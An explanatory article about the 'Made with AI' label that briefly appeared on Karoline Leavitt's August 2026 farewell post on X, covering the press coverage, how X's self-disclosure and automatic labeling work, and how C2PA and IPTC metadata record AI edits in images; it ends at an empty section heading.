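# Karoline Leavitt's White House farewell post and X's "Made with AI" label

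## The farewell post, the label and how it was reported

Karoline Leavitt was President Donald Trump's White House press secretary, his chief spokesperson, from January 2025 to August 2026. On 12 August 2026 she announced on the social network X that she would leave at the end of the month. The post, a long statement with two photos, carried a "Made with AI" label that later disappeared. Several news sites reported that Leavitt had used AI in the post, but they disagreed about whether she had used it for the text or one of the photos. Nobody has publicly shown which part of the post involved AI, or whether any part did.

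Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, using patterns learned from large numbers of examples. People can switch on the "Made with AI" label for their own posts on X (self-disclosure), or X can add it after checking an attached image (automatic labeling). In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, three months after Leavitt's post, that X was still testing an automated way to find and tag AI-made posts. Image files can also carry metadata, which is information about how the file was made that is stored inside it but isn't visible in the picture.

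### The announcement and the post

Leavitt took the job at 27 and is the youngest person to have held it. She was previously a spokesperson for MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Trump, according to *White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt, youngest person to hold role* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Oregon broadcaster OPB. She had her second child in May 2026 and had recently returned from leave.

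Leavitt's relations with the press were bad. Columbia Journalism Review criticized her attitude to facts and her constant attacks on the media. It also noted that the White House had taken control of the press pool, the small group of reporters who cover the president on behalf of the rest. The White House had also shared AI images before. In January, Fortune (2026) ran an Associated Press report on altered pictures and videos in the administration's social media posts. The academic Ramesh Srinivasan argued in the report that officials who share AI-generated content give other people in positions of power permission to share it unlabeled. Reporters therefore had reasons to look closely when a label appeared on a post by the president's spokesperson.

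Trump broke the news of Leavitt's departure on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that she was leaving to "spend more time with her beautiful young children and family" and would remain an outside adviser. Within minutes, Leavitt posted her farewell from her own account, @karolineleavitt.

Most of what the press quoted from the statement concerns motherhood. Leavitt wrote that raising a newborn while doing one of the world's most demanding jobs was rewarding and hard. She said that since returning to work she had felt that "I cannot be the best mom my two young children deserve" while giving the job the time it required. The rest is political and more conventional. In *Karoline Leavitt’s Most Memorable Moments as White House Press Secretary*, a piece for Time, Lee (2026) quoted her calling the role "the honor and adventure of a lifetime", thanking Trump for letting her speak on his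 behalf, and saying that she had "relished holding the liberal media accountable". She also promised to keep advocating for the Republican Party and closed by thanking the president's staff.

Both photos show Leavitt with Trump. The first, the one that later drew suspicion, shows them speaking to reporters outside the White House.

Leavitt said goodbye more than once, but the dispute about the label concerns only her post of 12 August. Arama (2026) covered a separate sign-off in *Karoline Leavitt Signs Off With a Tribute to Trump*, published on 27 August by the conservative site RedState under a headline that also contained the phrase "Adventure of a Lifetime". The same day, according to The Advocate, Leavitt told reporters outside the West Wing that leaving was "very bittersweet" and that she would miss them. The Advocate gave her last day as Thursday 27 August, while Olohan wrote in *Karoline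 Leavitt Departs Trump White House To Praise And Gratitude*, in the conservative Daily Wire, that she would leave on the Friday. One date may be her last day at work and the other the formal end of her employment.

An unrelated fabricated picture of Leavitt also circulated in August. It showed her, the vice president's wife Usha Vance and Katie Miller, the wife of a senior Trump aide, holding babies while the Trumps looked on. *FAKE Photo Shows Karoline Leavitt, Usha Vance, Katie Miller Holding Babies* (Payne, 2026), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, found no evidence that the group had ever posed for it. An online detection tool rated the image as AI-generated with 100% confidence. No comparable test of the two farewell photos appears to have been published.

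### The afternoon of 12 August

Latika Bourke, an Australian reporter, and Drew Harwell, who covers technology for The Washington Post, noticed the label almost at once. Three news sites reported it the same day. AlterNet was first, with *Karoline Leavitt torn apart after her exit note is flagged* (Burris, 2026), followed by Raw Story with *Karoline Leavitt's sentimental goodbye post was 'made with AI'* (2026) and The Daily Beast with *Karoline Leavitt, 28, Busted Using AI in Exit Statement*. In *Karoline Leavitt Resigns* (2026), published the next morning, IBTimes UK tried to explain what had triggered the label.

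The news sites print their publication times, and the times of the social media posts come from the posts' identification numbers. Dividing an X post's number by 4,194,304 (two to the power of 22) and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds between a fixed moment in November 2010 and the time of the post. For Leavitt's post, this gives 3:42 pm in Washington. Truth Social numbers its posts in a similar way.

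| Time in Washington | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:34 pm | Trump announces the departure on Truth Social |
| 3:42 pm | Leavitt publishes her post on X |
| 3:45 pm | Bourke points out the label |
| 3:56 pm | Harwell points out the label |
| 4:20 pm | AlterNet publishes the article by Burris |
| 5:06 pm | Raw Story publishes its article |
| 5:43 pm | The Daily Beast publishes its article |
| 7:13 pm | The Daily Beast updates the article, which blames the first photo |
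| "By nightfall" | The label disappears, according to IBTimes UK |

Bourke's post is the most informative entry because she wrote it less than three minutes after Leavitt published hers. The label therefore appeared immediately or almost immediately, before there was any news coverage that could have prompted it.

### What the headlines claimed and what reporters could see

A reporter looking at X that afternoon could see only a statement, two pictures and the label "Made with AI" underneath. The label did not indicate which part of the post it referred to.

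Harwell wrote that the post was marked "Made with AI", but he made no claim about how Leavitt had written it. Alongside this, he quoted a line from the statement in which Leavitt recalls speaking proudly of the administration's "many historic accomplishments". Readers who saw the two together would probably think the label referred to the prose. Bourke pointed to the label and added an eyes emoji.

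Raw Story built its article around the suggestion. Matthew Chapman's headline accurately quoted the label, "made with AI", but his article said "there was something off about her public statement" and called the label an asterisk on that statement. Chapman quoted the text at length but left out the photos, so his readers had no way of knowing that the post contained anything but words, and no reason to consider another explanation for the label.

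AlterNet went further in its headline, describing an "exit note" that had been "flagged for being AI". It treated a label on a post with three components as a finding about one of them. AlterNet revised the page at 7:27 pm, so readers at 4:20 may have seen a different headline.

The Daily Beast made the strongest claim and gave the most support for it. It used the word "busted" for Leavitt in its headline and stated as fact in the line below that she "used AI to craft her farewell". The article's writer, Vic Verbalaitis, was more careful in his first sentence, writing that she "appears to have used AI-generated content". He wrote that the first photo "appeared to be the AI culprit" because Leavitt looked different in it than in a similar picture that Anna Moneymaker of Getty Images took on 15 July 2025. The differences he listed were fuller hair, higher cheekbones, a narrower chin, a slimmer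 waist and a larger chest. The article itself used the phrase "slightly altered", but a caption went further and described the photo as apparently AI-generated.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Verbalaitis described the Getty picture as similar to the photo Leavitt posted, not as its untouched original. Two shots of the same person can differ because she turned her head, or because the photographers stood in different places or used different lenses. Even if someone did reshape her face and waist, they could have used ordinary retouching software without generative AI. Verbalaitis would have needed the original frame to show that the photo was altered, and further evidence, such as the file's metadata, to show that AI altered it.

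He evidently knew the question was open, since he reported asking the White House "what exactly in Leavitt's post was AI-generated", though that wording still implied that something was.

The next morning, IBTimes UK said in a subheading that "a forensic photo comparison" pointed to what had "really tripped X's detector". In the article's opening lines, Jim Manzon wrote that X had "slapped" the label on the post. He assumed that Leavitt had not switched the label on herself. "Forensic" is a strong word if it refers to the comparison in The Daily Beast, where a reporter set two pictures side by side and judged them by eye.

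By 17 August the coverage was more cautious. Atlanta Black Star's *‘Got to be Kidding Me!’*, an article mostly about Trump's jokes at Leavitt's expense, reported that the label was gone and that her use of AI was "still unsubstantiated". This is the most defensible conclusion in any of the coverage, but the article tied the uncertainty to the label's removal. The label would not have settled the matter even if it had stayed up, because it never identified what AI had supposedly done. Like Raw Story, Atlanta Black Star treated the affair as a question about her "resignation letter" and did not mention the photos.

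### Who reported the label and who left it out

Several of these outlets are openly hostile to the administration. Raw Story and AlterNet are left-wing sites under common ownership, so their articles are not independent judgments. Chapman's piece called Leavitt one of Trump's "most loyal attack dogs", and the page promoted another Raw Story article that described her goodbye as "snivelling" and a lie. A Daily Beast photo caption remarked on her skill as a "spin doctor". The Advocate's *Karoline Leavitt will tell her last lie from the White House podium* was also hostile, though it was not about AI.

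Bourke and Harwell each reported seeing the label, and The Daily Beast published a screenshot of it, so the outlets' politics don't cast doubt on whether it appeared. Their politics matter more for the claim that Leavitt used AI to write the post, which several of them quickly inferred from the label without further evidence. That conclusion suited readers who already disliked Leavitt, since it made a personal statement about her children look insincere.

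The larger news organizations mostly used the post as a source of quotations. The Associated Press story carried by OPB and the NPR report on the website of the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026) both quoted Leavitt's explanation about her children in full. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used the same passage, and Lee quoted the lines about Trump and the media. Each presented the words as Leavitt's own and did not mention the label alongside them. These journalists may not have seen the label, or they may have thought it too ambiguous to report. It hardly mattered for their purposes, because an official is responsible for a statement she publishes under her own name, whoever or whatever drafted it.

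### Replies, copies and the time of removal

There is no known response to the label from Leavitt, the White House or X. The Daily Beast reported that it had put a question to the White House but published no answer. A comment to a single reporter or a reply somewhere on X could have been missed.

No archived copy of the post with its label has turned up, although a public web archive may hold one. For now, the best visual record is the screenshot in The Daily Beast, which doesn't show when it was taken. A series of dated captures could show when the label disappeared and whether Leavitt's text or photos changed at the same time.

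It is unclear exactly when the label was removed. The last sighting with an exact time is Harwell's post at 3:56 pm. IBTimes UK reported that the label was gone "by nightfall", and the sun set in Washington at about eight that evening. The label was up for at least 14 minutes and, if Manzon meant nightfall in Washington, probably for less than five hours. It is not publicly known whether Leavitt's side or X removed it.

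## How X puts "Made with AI" on a post

The "Made with AI" label looks the same to readers whether the author switched it on or X's software added it. Authors can remove a label they set themselves, but a blogger who tested the feature in March could not remove one that X had added. X introduced both kinds of labeling that month, about five months before Leavitt's farewell.

### From "Manipulated media" to "Made with AI"

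X already had a different warning, "Manipulated media", for pictures and videos that it considers deceptive, whatever tools people used to make them. In November 2025, the warning appeared under a faked video that seemed to show that the US Department of Homeland Security's X account was based in Israel, according to PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels* (2025). The warning's "Find out more" link led to X's policy on authenticity.

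Elon Musk, who owns X, publicized the warning on 28 January 2026 by sharing a post from DogeDesigner, an anonymous account that often announces X's new features. Neither explained how the warning worked, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk teases a new image-labeling system for X* asked whether ordinary Photoshop edits would count, but X had not said.

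The "Made with AI" label instead tells readers that somebody used AI, whether or not the result is misleading. The first public sign of it came around 22 February, when the app researcher Nima Owji posted an image of a switch X was developing to mark posts as containing "synthetically generated content". Social Media Today expected X to require people to use the switch for AI content, but X did not. The site also doubted that relying on users would work, since automated accounts could keep posting fake material until X banned them, then start again under new names.

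Nikita Bier, X's head of product, argued at about the same time that people open X to find out what others really think, so the platform's long-term value depends on their knowing when they are reading AI output. PiunikaWeb's *X to roll out made with AI labels to tackle AI-generated spam* (2026) also reported his view that much of the AI-written text on X comes from real people who use language models to communicate, rather than from automated accounts. He said his team was working on more than a switch. Bier was therefore thinking about text as well as images when X designed the label, and a politician's statement drafted with a chatbot would fit his description. PiunikaWeb called using AI only to improve one's own writing a gray area.

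On 1 March X's account for creators announced "content disclosures". The announcement led with a "Paid Partnership" label for sponsored posts, which helps creators comply with US advertising rules, according to *Social media platform X adds built-in disclosure tool for ads* (Çelebi, 2026). X introduced the AI label at the same time, but less prominently. Roboin Blog's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026) covered both labels and described the AI one as optional. *X Rolls Out “Made with AI” Label for Content Creators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported the rollout on 2 March. Yet Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), about a rule Bier announced on 3 March, still described the AI switch as a test with no release date. X may have released it gradually, or Engadget may have missed the launch.

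At first only authors could apply the label. By 24 March X was also adding it automatically to posts with certain images, and some users were complaining that it had appeared on posts they had not labelled.

Meta had a similar experience with a "Made with AI" label, which it dropped before X launched its own. In May 2024, Meta began putting the label on content across its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Photographers found it on pictures they had barely edited, and PetaPixel reported that cropping an image in Photoshop could be enough to trigger it. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* recounts that Meta then changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content that people had edited with AI as well as content they had made with it.

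### Self-disclosure

The most detailed public account of the label comes from Roboin Blog, the site of a web programmer who writes about X and has built a tool for detecting hidden restrictions on X accounts. Roboin Blog's *How to set the "Made with AI" label on X posts* gives the steps. To label a new post:

1. Open the screen for writing a post.
2. Press the flag icon at the bottom, which opens a menu called "Content disclosure".
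3. Turn on the switch marked "Made with AI".
4. Publish the post.

After publishing, an author can open the post, press the menu button at its top right, choose "Content disclosure" and use the same switch. The author can also turn the switch off there, so a label set by hand can appear or disappear without any change to the post's words or pictures.

The caption under the switch reads "Mark this post as containing synthetically generated content". The label applies to the whole post, and the menu has no option for marking only the text or only a photo. Roboin Blog's *What does "Made with AI" on X posts mean* (2026) lists some uses of AI that could explain the label, such as rewriting a chatbot's first draft or changing one corner of a photo. On a post like Leavitt's, with a long text and two pictures, the label would look the same whether a chatbot had tidied a single sentence or an image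 generator had produced both photos.

The switch also relies entirely on authors to disclose their own AI use. An author could turn it on by mistake, or out of caution after using a spelling tool with AI features, or leave it off a wholly AI-written essay. Roboin Blog warned that neither the presence nor the absence of a label proved whether AI was used. X had not officially announced when authors should use the switch, so two careful people could make different choices about the same post.

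### Automatic labeling

When an author attaches an image, X's software automatically checks it for signs of AI. If it finds any, the message "AI-generated content detected" appears, and X then labels the post. Roboin Blog's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* paraphrased Bier's explanation that X was trying to protect the global town square of the next era. That is a reason for having the feature, but it doesn't explain how X decides which posts to label.

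A better clue is the message's internal name, COMPOSE_VIEW_C2PA_AI_DETECTED_TOAST. Programmers call a small message that pops up briefly a "toast", and the compose view is the screen for writing a post. C2PA, known to consumers as Content Credentials, is an open standard for signed metadata that records a file's origin and edits. The name suggests that X checks the picture before the author publishes, by reading the file's metadata. It does not prove this, because programmers often keep an old name after changing the code behind it, and X could have added other checks without changing the name.

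If the check does run at that stage, a post can carry an automatic label from the moment it appears, just as it can carry one the author switched on. Bourke saw the label within three minutes of Leavitt's post, which is consistent with either.

X has not published a list of the edits that trigger the label. AI Productivity's *X Now Labels AI-Generated and AI-Edited Photos Automatically*, an undated item that does not name its source, reported that the system covers photos that are only partly AI-made, such as a real photograph whose background someone has removed with an AI tool. Roboin Blog also said the check looks for AI editing as well as AI generation. If that is right, the label's wording is misleading for many of the pictures it covers, because "made" suggests that AI produced the whole image.

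Brendan Keefe, an investigative reporter at the Atlanta television station WANF, seems to have run into this in October 2026. He posted a picture from his coverage of the Enron scandal 25 years earlier, apparently after using AI to sharpen it, and a "Made with AI" tag appeared. He quickly deleted the post and put it up again with the blurry photo. FTVLive's *That Pesky AI Label* (2026), which reported the incident, did not name the platform, but the wording matches X's, and Meta had abandoned it by then. If the platform was X, it gave a real news photo the same label it gives images of invented events.

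### The Roboin test

In March the Roboin blogger tried to work out what triggers automatic labeling. The blogger generated one image each with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company offers on X. Hive's commercial AI detector, which estimates from an image's content whether AI made it, rated all three as AI-generated with 99.9% confidence. The blogger then posted each image on X.

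| Image from | Does the service support C2PA? | Hive's rating | Did X add the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 99.9% AI | Yes |
| Gemini | Yes | 99.9% AI | No |
| Grok | No | 99.9% AI | No |

X failed to label two of the three AI images, both obvious cases, including one made by Grok, the chatbot on its own platform. X puts a visible watermark on Grok's images, so readers may have had another way to recognize that one. Hive's software identified all three, and X should have too if it had been running a comparable detector on the images themselves. The result is consistent with a system that relies mainly on metadata and overlooks AI images without it.

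The Gemini image is hard to explain, because Google's service also supports C2PA. The blogger also found posts by people who said that X had labeled their Gemini images, and by others who said it had labeled pictures made without any AI. The blogger concluded that X probably used C2PA as one of several factors, along with its own criteria.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard, so a simpler explanation for the Gemini result may be that X's software recognized only OpenAI's version in March. That would have produced exactly the pattern in the table even if X relied on C2PA alone. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), published by IPTC, the body that maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, reported the same gap in Pinterest's software, though it did not discuss X. The Gemini file could also have lost its metadata before it reached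 X, because the blogger's write-up records which services support C2PA but does not mention an inspection of the three files.

The complaints about false positives are harder to explain, and nobody seems to have checked them. Some of those users may have been right, while others may have used AI without thinking of it that way. According to the blogger, Magic Eraser, a Google Photos tool for removing unwanted objects, leaves C2PA metadata in the file. Someone who used it to remove a stranger from a holiday photo could honestly call the photo real and be surprised by the label.

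In the test, the blogger could turn a self-set "Made with AI" label on and off, but could not use the same switch to remove a label that X had imposed. When the blogger opened the disclosure menu for the post with the ChatGPT image, which X had labeled, the switch was gray and would not move.

One blogger ran this test with three images, five months before Leavitt's post. All three were wholly AI-generated, so the test doesn't show how X treats photos retouched with AI, which is what The Daily Beast suspected in Leavitt's case. The blogger did not report testing an ordinary camera photo, so the results can't be used to estimate how often X labels pictures by mistake. The finding about removal is stronger than the finding about detection, because a gray switch is a deliberate design choice and one clear example is enough to show that it existed. But X could have changed the design at any time,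 or given some accounts other options.

On 10 June the blogger updated the article with the devices and app versions used in the test, and listed no change to the results. X does not appear to have announced any change to the label between then and August.

### Text, edits and appeals

There is no good evidence that X checked the wording of posts for AI. Roboin Blog described a check on images, and the internal name of the pop-up message refers to a standard for recording where files come from. Text typed or pasted into X normally has no such record. To label it automatically, X would need software that guesses from the prose whether AI wrote it, and neither Bier nor anyone else at X is known to have announced such software.

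One source does describe such a system, though nothing else supports its account. *X Tests Real-Time AI Content Detection, Prompting Users to Label Synthetic Posts* (2026), from the anonymous blog The AI Era, reported that X was preparing an alert for posts whose text looked machine-written. The blog attributed this to people who had examined X's code, and it gave the alert nearly the same wording as the message in the Roboin test. It may well have been describing the same message and taken "content" to mean text.

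Some reporters treated the label as proof that Leavitt had used a chatbot. That conclusion requires either that someone on her side switched the label on because of the text, or that X had an undisclosed text detector. X could have built one by August, and Bier had a motive, since he had said in February that he was worried about people posting AI prose.

It is also unclear what happens to an automatic label when an author edits a post or replaces its photo. The Roboin blogger tried to turn the label off from the menu but did not report trying either of these changes. Replacing the photo might remove the label if X ties it to the image, but the label might stay if X ties it to the post. Keefe avoided the problem by deleting the post and starting again with a different file, but doing this loses the replies and the original time of posting.

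Users had no clear way to appeal the label. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the policy page behind the "Manipulated media" warning, ends with a general invitation to appeal if X has made a mistake. The page is dated April 2025, almost a year before the "Made with AI" label existed, and does not mention it. In January, TechCrunch called for X to say whether users could dispute a "Manipulated media" warning other than through Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Nobody has described a form or button for contesting the "Made with AI" label as it worked in August. An official with contacts at X might have been able to ask someone there directly.

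X has since begun to address both problems. On 10 November Michael O'Herlihy, its head of brand safety, presented examples of new labels at a conference in New York. The labels would show how the author had used AI and give more detail about why X had flagged the post. Hutchinson reported that authors would get more chances to refute a label, and that X hoped to train its detection system on their answers. O'Herlihy said that X now relied more on automated tagging because it was much faster. If Leavitt's post had carried such a label, reporters might not have had to guess which part it referred to.

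### What X required authors to disclose

For most posts, X did not require authors to disclose AI use. PiunikaWeb had suggested in February that suspending accounts for unlabeled AI posts would control spam very effectively, but X left the switch optional.

The exception came on 3 March, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and fake footage of the war spread across social media. Bier announced that X would stop paying creators who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. A first offense would suspend them for 90 days from X's revenue-sharing program, which pays users according to how much attention their posts receive, and another would remove them permanently. Engadget called this X's first rule requiring any kind of AI disclosure. The rule did not cover still images, text, or people outside the program. 404 Media (2026)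 pointed out that it stopped people from earning money but not from sharing the videos.

Bier said that X would find offenders through Community Notes, or through metadata "or other signals" from AI tools. That phrase is the closest X came to describing its methods in public, and the "other signals" could include something besides metadata. But Bier was talking about war videos, and he didn't say what the other signals were.

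Both methods miss a lot. X shows a Community Note only when users who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful, so many accurate notes never appear. In *Briefing*, an issue of their newsletter on digital deception, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) looked at notes about AI-made images and videos of the Iran war. They found 11 posts with a visible note and at least 38 proposed notes that had not received enough ratings to appear. The posts with hidden notes had 47 million views in total, compared with 36 million for those with visible notes. An earlier audit by the same publication found that AI companies add metadata unevenly and that platforms often fail to detect it.

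One account in the sample belonged to the businessman Grant Cardone, who shared an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai on fire. Although the video was plainly fake, Bier, X's head of product, asked Cardone to label it himself using the switch. Cardone ignored him and left the video up. This happened before X began labeling images automatically, and X's published rules gave Bier other options if he thought the video was harmful.

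Those rules are in the Authenticity policy, which covers everyone on X. It bans pictures and videos that are "significantly and deceptively altered" in a way that changes their meaning, if they could cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or do serious harm. Its examples include fabricated depictions of real people. X can limit a post's reach, require its deletion or suspend the account. The policy also mentions filters and enhancements, but only where they fundamentally change how people understand the picture.

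A flattering retouch of a farewell photo would be very unlikely to meet that test, and the ban on manipulated media does not cover the wording of a statement. Leavitt could have used AI to retouch the photo or write the statement without breaking any publicly known X rule, and she would have had no duty to disclose it.

### The White House's altered arrest photo

Readers can learn little about an edit's importance from whether X labels it, as X's treatment of a much more serious case seven months earlier shows. In January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photo on X of an agent leading her away in handcuffs. About half an hour later the White House's official account posted what looked like the same photo with a different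 face. Levy Armstrong looks composed and defiant in Noem's version but is crying in the White House's. PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* cited The Guardian's observation that her skin also appeared darker.

The White House did not explain how it had altered the picture. PetaPixel assumed that somebody had used AI, which is likely given how realistic the tears were, but a skilled retoucher could have done it by hand. The picture was clearly altered, because Noem had already published the original. Reporters had no original to compare with Leavitt's farewell photo.

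X users attached a Community Note stating that the image was "digitally altered" and that the White House had not disclosed this. There were no reports of X itself adding a warning. The "Made with AI" label did not exist yet, but the "Manipulated media" warning did. When Musk promoted that warning on 28 January, PetaPixel observed that the arrest photo still did not carry it. On a plain reading of X's policy, the photo was a strong candidate, because a government account had changed a real person's apparent reaction to her arrest and presented the image as authentic. The policy allows X to do nothing when it cannot reliably tell whether an image is misleading, but in this case the unaltered version was on X for comparison.

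The note was more useful to readers than the later label on Leavitt's post because it identified the image as the problem and explained what was wrong with it. The people who wrote the note had also looked at the image, whereas an automatic "Made with AI" label can appear without anyone doing so.

Officials mocked the criticism. "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue," wrote Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, after accusing the critics of defending people who had committed heinous crimes. Abigail Jackson, a deputy press secretary in Leavitt's office, shared a post making fun of the complaints. For *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, Huamani (2026) asked outside experts about this defense. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thought officials were calling the picture a meme to try to pass it off as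 a joke, like the cartoonish AI images the White House had shared before. He found the purpose of this one much more ambiguous. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally admired the White House's social media work, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognize it as a meme at once, but their grandparents might not.

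## How an image file records the use of AI

X's automatic labeling seems to rely mainly on metadata that other companies' software writes into image files. If X itself added the label to Leavitt's post, one of her two photos probably contained a record of AI use. Such a record can indicate whether AI generated the whole picture or made a small edit to a real photo, but a platform may show the same label for both. Many AI images contain no such record.

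### What a C2PA manifest contains

The C2PA standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose leading members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. X was not among the eleven steering committee members that Make Influence's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* (2026) listed in late August. But the standard is open, so X can read the records without belonging to the group.

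C2PA calls each record a manifest. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) gives the example of a camera that writes a manifest when it takes a photo. The camera's software gathers statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the location, and calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image data. It lists the statements and the hash in a document called a claim, signs the claim with a secret digital key and stores everything inside the JPEG file.

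The hash ties the manifest to one picture. SHA-256, a common way of calculating hashes, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 letters and digits, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different code. A platform that receives the photo can calculate the hash again and compare it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, somebody has altered the picture since the camera signed the manifest, or has attached the manifest to the wrong picture.

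The signature shows whose key signed the manifest. C2PA keeps a list of organizations that it trusts to issue certificates for the keys in cameras and software. The certificates are a long-established type because C2PA's design goals favor existing standards over new ones (C2PA, 2025). A valid signature on an edited photo would normally identify the software, not the person using it. Even if one of Leavitt's photos had a manifest from an AI tool, it might not show whether she, an aide or the photographer had used the tool.

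Signing protects the statements from later changes but doesn't make them true. C2PA's principles limit the standard to checking that a manifest is correctly formed, belongs to the picture and is free from tampering. A manifest can also be incomplete. An earlier version of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, lets a program declare that it has listed every edit. Without that declaration, anyone reading the manifest may assume that there were unlisted edits.

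### Which edits count as AI

Every ordinary manifest lists actions, such as "created", "opened", "cropped" or "edited". A program can add the time of each action, the software used and a digital source type, a standard field showing whether the content came from a camera, a person's edits or generative AI. So one file can record a human-made original and a later AI edit separately, as C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) points out.

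The source types come from IPTC, the photo metadata body. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* defines more than a dozen, of which these matter most for a photo like Leavitt's:

| Value in the file | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | A camera recorded a real scene | A photo straight from the camera |
| humanEdits | A person edited the picture with non-generative tools | Retouching by hand |
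| algorithmicallyEnhanced | Software corrected the picture without changing its main content | Noise reduction |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone edited the picture with generative AI | Filling the gap left by a removed object |
| compositeSynthetic | The picture combines several elements, at least one of them from generative AI | A real person in front of a generated background |
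| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Generative AI created the picture | An image made from a written prompt |

Cropping and color correction don't count as AI in this scheme. In C2PA's example, a newspaper editor crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. The manifest lists both changes and refers to the original, but does not indicate generative AI. Pictures that a phone camera merges from several exposures are also outside the AI categories, as long as the merging software is not generative.

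Whether an edit counts as human or AI depends on the kind of tool, not the amount of change. Slimming a person's waist by hand is a human edit, however misleading the result, while using generative AI to remove one speck of dust is an AI edit. IPTC's example for an older version of the human-edit category was a retouched photo in a magazine. Sharpening can be either kind of edit, which may explain why a tag appeared on Keefe's sharpened Enron photo.

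### How one small edit can lead to a label

A guide published two weeks before Leavitt's farewell, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), works through the case of a photo with an unwanted tree in the background. With the upload to a platform added, the process goes like this:

1. Someone opens the photo in an editing program. The program starts a manifest with an "opened" action that points to the original file.
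2. They select the tree, and a generative tool replaces it with new background. The program adds an "edited" action with the source type for editing with generative AI.
3. The program records where the change is, as a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high, with a note that the original contained a tree.
4. When they save the photo, the program calculates a hash of the new version, signs the manifest and stores it in the file.
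5. They attach the photo to a post. The platform's software finds the manifest, checks the signature and the hash, and searches the actions for a source type that indicates AI.
6. The platform decides what to show its readers.

In a 12-megapixel photo, a common size for phones, the rectangle would cover about 1.3% of the image. C2PA suggests that an app could mark that area on the picture. A platform could also describe the photo as edited with AI, or put "Made with AI" under the whole post, as X reportedly does for partly edited images. Readers would learn almost nothing about the manifest's contents from that label.

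C2PA allows programs to leave out the position of an edit, and some do. In another of the guide's examples, an AI tool enhances an existing picture, and the program gives that action the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which is also used for wholly generated images. Software that searched only for this value would classify the enhanced photo as wholly generated. To tell the two apart, it would also need to check whether the manifest began with "opened" or "created", and what the manifest of any earlier file contained.

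The guide applies the same method to documents. In one example, a PDF's manifest identifies three paragraphs that an AI writing assistant generated. Leavitt's statement was text in a post, so it had no manifest.

### How a photo loses its manifest

A screenshot of the treeless photo would probably not get the label. The phone or computer makes a new file from the colors on the screen, without copying the original's metadata. The generated background would look the same, but a platform would have no manifest to read. IPTC has a source type for screen captures, so a device could record that the new file was a screenshot, but this wouldn't reveal the earlier edit.

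For PetaPixel's 2024 article *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’*, a reporter generated a picture of a monkey with Meta's AI tool. Instagram, which Meta owns, labeled the downloaded file but not a screenshot of it, even though the screenshot still showed Meta's AI watermark. Pasting an AI-edited photo into a new Photoshop document and saving it also avoided the label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not*.

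An image file can lose its manifest accidentally. MWM, a market intelligence site, notes that C2PA metadata often disappears when people share files across platforms. The lack of a manifest in a copy of Leavitt's photo downloaded from X would therefore reveal little, because the file that she or an aide uploaded could still have contained one. Settling the question would require that uploaded file or X's log of what its software found in it.

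### Which editing tools write a manifest

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, now attaches C2PA metadata whenever someone uses a qualifying generative AI tool in its apps. Adobe says in an undated FAQ that users cannot turn this off, because new laws require it. The metadata can include the app, the AI model, the date and time, and whether AI generated the whole file or only modified it. Adobe's "traditional AI-powered features" do not trigger the metadata. Adobe does not add a visible label, and each platform decides what to display.

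An editor can produce two photos that look the same but have different metadata. PetaPixel removed a speck from a photo with Photoshop's Generative Fill, and Instagram labeled it "Made with AI". When PetaPixel removed the speck with the Spot Healing Brush, the Clone Stamp or Content-Aware Fill, which don't use generative AI, the result looked identical and Instagram added no label.

Its wider tests in June 2024 also turned up some surprises:

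| Adobe tool | Technology | Did Instagram add the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Fill | Generative AI | Yes |
| Generative Expand | Generative AI | Yes |
| Generative Remove (test version) | Generative AI | No |
| Sky Replacement, Neural Filters, Super Resolution | Older Adobe AI | No |
| Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill | Conventional editing | No |

Generative Remove went undetected because Adobe had not yet connected it to C2PA. Adobe told PetaPixel it would do so when the tool left testing, so this gap has probably closed. Generative Expand may account for some of the complaints about cropping. It adds generated scenery beyond the edges of a photo, and Photoshop offers it within the crop tool. A photographer could use it and remember only cropping the picture.

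Other companies record AI use in different ways. IPTC reported in March 2026 that OpenAI and Google's Gemini put the digital source type inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI put it in ordinary photo metadata without a C2PA signature. Google's Magic Eraser also uses C2PA. In PetaPixel's tests, images from the online version of the image generator Stable Diffusion got no label on Instagram.

### Meta's labels on real photographs

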